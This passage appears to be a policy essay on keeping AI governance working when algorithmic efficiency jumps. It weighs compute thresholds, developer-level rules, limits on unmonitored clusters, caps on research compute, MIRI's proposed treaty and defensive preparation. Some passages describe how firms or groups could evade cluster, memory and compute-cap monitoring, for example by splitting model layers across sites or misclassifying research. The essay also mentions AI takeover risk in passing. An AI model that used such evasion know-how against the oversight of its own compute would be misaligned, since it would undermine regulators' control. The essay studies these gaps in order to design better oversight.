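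A regulator must also decide whose models to test, and it has usually used compute thresholds to do so. By Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025, lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP to match a hundredfold efficiency gain would have increased the number of models to test about tenfold. Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as the British and American institutes already do, but only once the public can download them too. Capability triggers therefore cope well with sudden efficiency gains by developers the regulator already watches, but badly with gains by developers it doesn't know about.

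### Rules that attach to the developer

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even an adjustable threshold relies on the wrong unit, the model. A definition that fits one generation of models may not fit the next. Reasoning models, for example, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Because a company lasts longer than any of its models, the framework would regulate the largest AI companies as institutions, much as financial regulators watch a few big banks whose failure could harm everyone.

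Such a rule might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover all of the company's models, including small internal ones that the FRONTIER Act could miss. A tenfold efficiency gain wouldn't change the company's spending, so the rule would keep working as long as the new method stayed inside large companies.

Once the method spread, the rule would not cover small developers. A company could also try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among several legal entities, so regulators would have to add up the spending of related firms. Developer rules help regulators see what the leading companies are doing, but they do little to contain the methods that others can copy from those companies.

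### Limits on unmonitored clusters

Containment depends more on hardware. MIRI's treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or work together on the same job. A training run spread over several exempt sites would therefore break the rule, but inspectors would still have to find it.

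MIRI's researchers calculate that 16 H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If a sudden tenfold efficiency gain cut the compute required for a training run from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could complete the run in two years. A second tenfold gain would reduce that to about ten weeks. To restore the two years, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two.

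Inspectors couldn't quickly enforce a lower limit on chips. MIRI's researchers think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They already consider 16 chips a challenge, and they mention eight as a possible later limit.

Barnett suggests that a maximum memory for exempt clusters might block distributed training without lowering the limit on computing capacity. Most such methods need a full copy of the model at every site, so at 16 bytes per parameter the largest model that fits in 1,280 GB has

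1,280 GB / 16 bytes = 80 billion parameters

That would exclude DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, but not Covenant-72B. A limit of 320 GB, the memory of four H100s, would allow only 20 billion parameters. It would also keep anyone from running GLM-5.3 at full speed on exempt hardware, since it takes about 400 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

Memory limits have two weaknesses. First, participants can each hold a few layers of a model instead of a full copy, as Pluralis's volunteers did. Second, smaller models keep improving. If the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score keeps halving every 3.5 months, a model with 80 billion parameters would match today's 744-billion-parameter models in about 11 months. At ten times that pace, it would take five weeks.

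Governments could also look for network traffic from distributed training. Barnett proposes enlisting internet providers but expects skilled adversaries to evade them. For monitored data centers, Scher and Thiergart favor dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the updates that chips exchange in ordinary training. The sites that trained Covenant-72B cut their traffic about 4,400-fold, so such limits would have to be much tighter than once seemed necessary.

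### Caps on research compute

All of these repairs respond to efficiency gains after they happen. A cap on research compute would slow the gains. Larsen and Dean propose starting with disclosure. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours used and the person or program that started it. Software and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and AI agents' work on either.

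The company might publish its compute totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap might reduce capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute to 19% and raise customers' share from 19% to 51%.

Their proposed cap is 15%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough idea of the effect:

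software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If people do all the research and only their experiments lose compute, progress slows by a factor of 4.3^0.45, or 1.9. If AI agents do all the research and lose compute in the same proportion, it slows by a factor of 4.3. A tenfold gain that would have taken four weeks would then take about 17 weeks.

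The effect fades because the cap is a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, 15% of it will equal the original research budget after 18 months, or after 11 months if growth is fivefold. These figures fit Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

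The evidence conflicts on how much such caps would slow the search for better algorithms. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon, but they assume that progress depends on experimental compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI assistance too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, and that AI's share falls from 80% to less than half after accounting for growth in research compute. A smaller share would make a cap more effective.

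However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Even very tight compute caps would probably not have slowed algorithmic progress dramatically, because developers found many of the innovations with little compute. A cap might therefore do more to slow the leading developers than to stop the small, low-compute improvements that weaken thresholds.

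Companies would also have strong reasons to cheat. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers limits on inputs fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capabilities research precisely, and that their basic auditing method wouldn't withstand a company determined to evade a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

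An earlier proposal from AI Futures Project avoids some of the sorting. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. They would have less reason to hide valuable capabilities work in the safety budget, because they would have to publish it. The government would measure how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the percentages accordingly.

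Another option in the same proposal would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), argues that compute caps are about as good as such lags or slightly better, and that ideally both would be used. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag helps more over the long term. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that even a lag requires verified accounts of compute, since a company could otherwise run its newest model on chips that no auditor monitors.

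Capabilities research may not be the right place to take compute from. In a simulation in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), moving compute from customers to safety research early on cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule that also took compute from capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. But Gan's model concerns the risk from a leading lab during a takeoff, so it leaves out the benefit of keeping thresholds useful against everyone else.

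If research were running at ten times its normal pace and methods took six months to leak, a cap that slowed research by a factor of 4.3 would cut the leader's efficiency advantage from 100,000× to about 15×, so a leak would do far less damage.

A national cap would leave foreign developers free to catch up. However, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. The United States would keep that advantage while slowing down if export controls held.

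### Restricting the research itself

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains why any ceiling on capabilities gets harder to enforce over time. While the ceiling holds, chips and algorithms keep improving, so reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper and more groups can do it. The essay calls this accumulated potential an overhang. A large overhang also makes cheating more tempting, because a violator would gain more. Governments must eventually raise the ceiling or restrict the improvements.

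MIRI's treaty takes the second course. Its main provisions work together:

1. Within 120 days, each country moves all clusters above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities and registers their chips.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to those facilities. Factories that inspectors can't monitor stop making AI chips.
3. Countries ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist.
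4. American and Chinese inspectors approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
5. Countries restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve distributed training, or produce better AI chips.

Members could demand inspections of suspicious sites, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours if both the United States and China agreed. Violations could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centers.

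Post-training has a separate limit because governments can't recall published weights but can try to prevent large modifications to them. GLM-5.3 shows how much this limit might matter, since Z.ai attributes the model's gains to post-training. If that post-training took between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the rules would have stopped it only if inspectors had refused approval. If it took less than 10^22 FLOP, it wouldn't have needed approval.

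MIRI's researchers give three reasons for restricting research. Ordinary progress steadily lowers compute requirements. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The researchers cite an estimate that the Transformer cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. Finally, a different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip monitoring would be useless. Sudden discoveries matter most in a takeoff, because governments might get no warning of them.

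Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *The Closing Window* also ranks the ways governments could lose control, from easiest to hardest to reverse. They could reverse a failure of chip monitoring and could find hidden hardware, though with difficulty, but continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse. Even if a government seizes chips or lowers a threshold, it can't make thousands of researchers forget a method. Since nobody knows how much progress would be too much, Barnett recommends acting before clear warning signs appear.

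This judgment seems right for methods that have spread, but a method known to only one company is easier to contain. The judgment is also less alarming if future gains depend on scale, because a limit on training runs would then slow those gains too.

Verification would be the hardest part. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. After the Cold War, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and the treaty's designers suggest similar incentives. Inspectors could also find evidence of forbidden research if a declared training run used an unfamiliar method.

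But a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without attracting attention. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Barnett also notes that a government may not want inspectors in its classified laboratories even if it has nothing to hide, and its rivals couldn't then be sure that it was hiding nothing. The number of people also grows quickly beyond the core group, with about 70,000 attending the top AI conferences and around a million working for the main chip companies.

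The treaty would hinder science considerably. It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, but better general methods often help those applications too. Its ban on more efficient AI chips would also prevent savings in electricity and money. MIRI's researchers accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend the treaty's restrictions only as necessary to prevent human extinction. They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralize chips, but think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

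Research restrictions become much weaker once AI does the research. Interviewing 5,000 people reveals little if a company can run millions of AI researchers, or if one person can run a dozen at home. The treaty lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, these didn't seem able to advance AI research substantially. A year later, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. The treaty's assumption is no longer safe, although this figure doesn't establish that AI can find major new algorithms without people.

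Governments would then have to monitor inference as well as training. They could look for prohibited uses or check that chips run only approved models. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because inspectors would need to know about every copy of a model. They see promise in keeping the weights inside a few secure data centers and monitoring those closely, but this can't be done for models whose weights are already public.

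The treaty would withstand a first sudden tenfold gain in efficiency better than the other repairs. A capability whose compute requirement fell to 10^24 FLOP would still be at the edge of the ban, and monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP. One or two more such gains would use up the treaty's margin on exempt hardware. The treaty therefore has to be in force before a takeoff starts, but MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

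Barnett suggests less burdensome preparations in the meantime. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them, and place resident inspectors in AI companies. None of these measures would stop AI development, but they would help governments find hardware faster if they later decided to restrict it.

### Using the time to build defenses

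The alternative to permanent containment is to accept that capabilities will spread and use the critical period to build defenses, as Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest. Software fixes and controls on dangerous materials keep working after a compute threshold fails.

The essay on slowing AI progress argues that the timing of a delay matters more than its length. Preparation is most useful when a dangerous capability is close enough to study but hasn't arrived. A six-month pause long before that point might gain nothing, because progress could speed up afterward as companies used the chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause. The essay favors a slowdown that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more, with a cap on research compute, a tax just below the cap, and a separate limit on the largest training runs.

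Leicht likewise sees slower progress as a way to avoid harsher intervention. If defenders have time to adapt, governments have less reason to shut down companies or take over the industry. Events in 2026 give this some support, because early access to Claude Mythos Preview let defenders find thousands of flaws before similar abilities became public. But Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed that fixes can reach users too late.

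A sudden tenfold gain threatens this strategy by shortening the time available. If the new methods spread as quickly as the leader found them, five months of warning would shrink to two weeks. AI can help find and repair flaws faster, but hospitals and factories may still take months to install the repairs. The essay suggests automatic triggers that would slow research once measured progress passed a set speed, without waiting for officials to agree. These triggers would need the same verified accounts of compute that a cap would.

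Delay gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model from the company holding it, and it makes nobody safer unless people use the time to prepare effectively. Defense may also cost far more than attack, and MIRI's researchers give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that attackers may have the advantage for a while even in areas where defense eventually wins, such as computer security. They consider adaptation inadequate against superintelligence, which could produce kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for.

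That objection is strong for a system no one can control, but weaker for the dangers open-weight models pose now. Fixing software flaws faster protects people from hacking whether an attacker's model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP to train. Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects against biological weapons in the same way, as long as suppliers everywhere take part and an attacker can't make the DNA without them.
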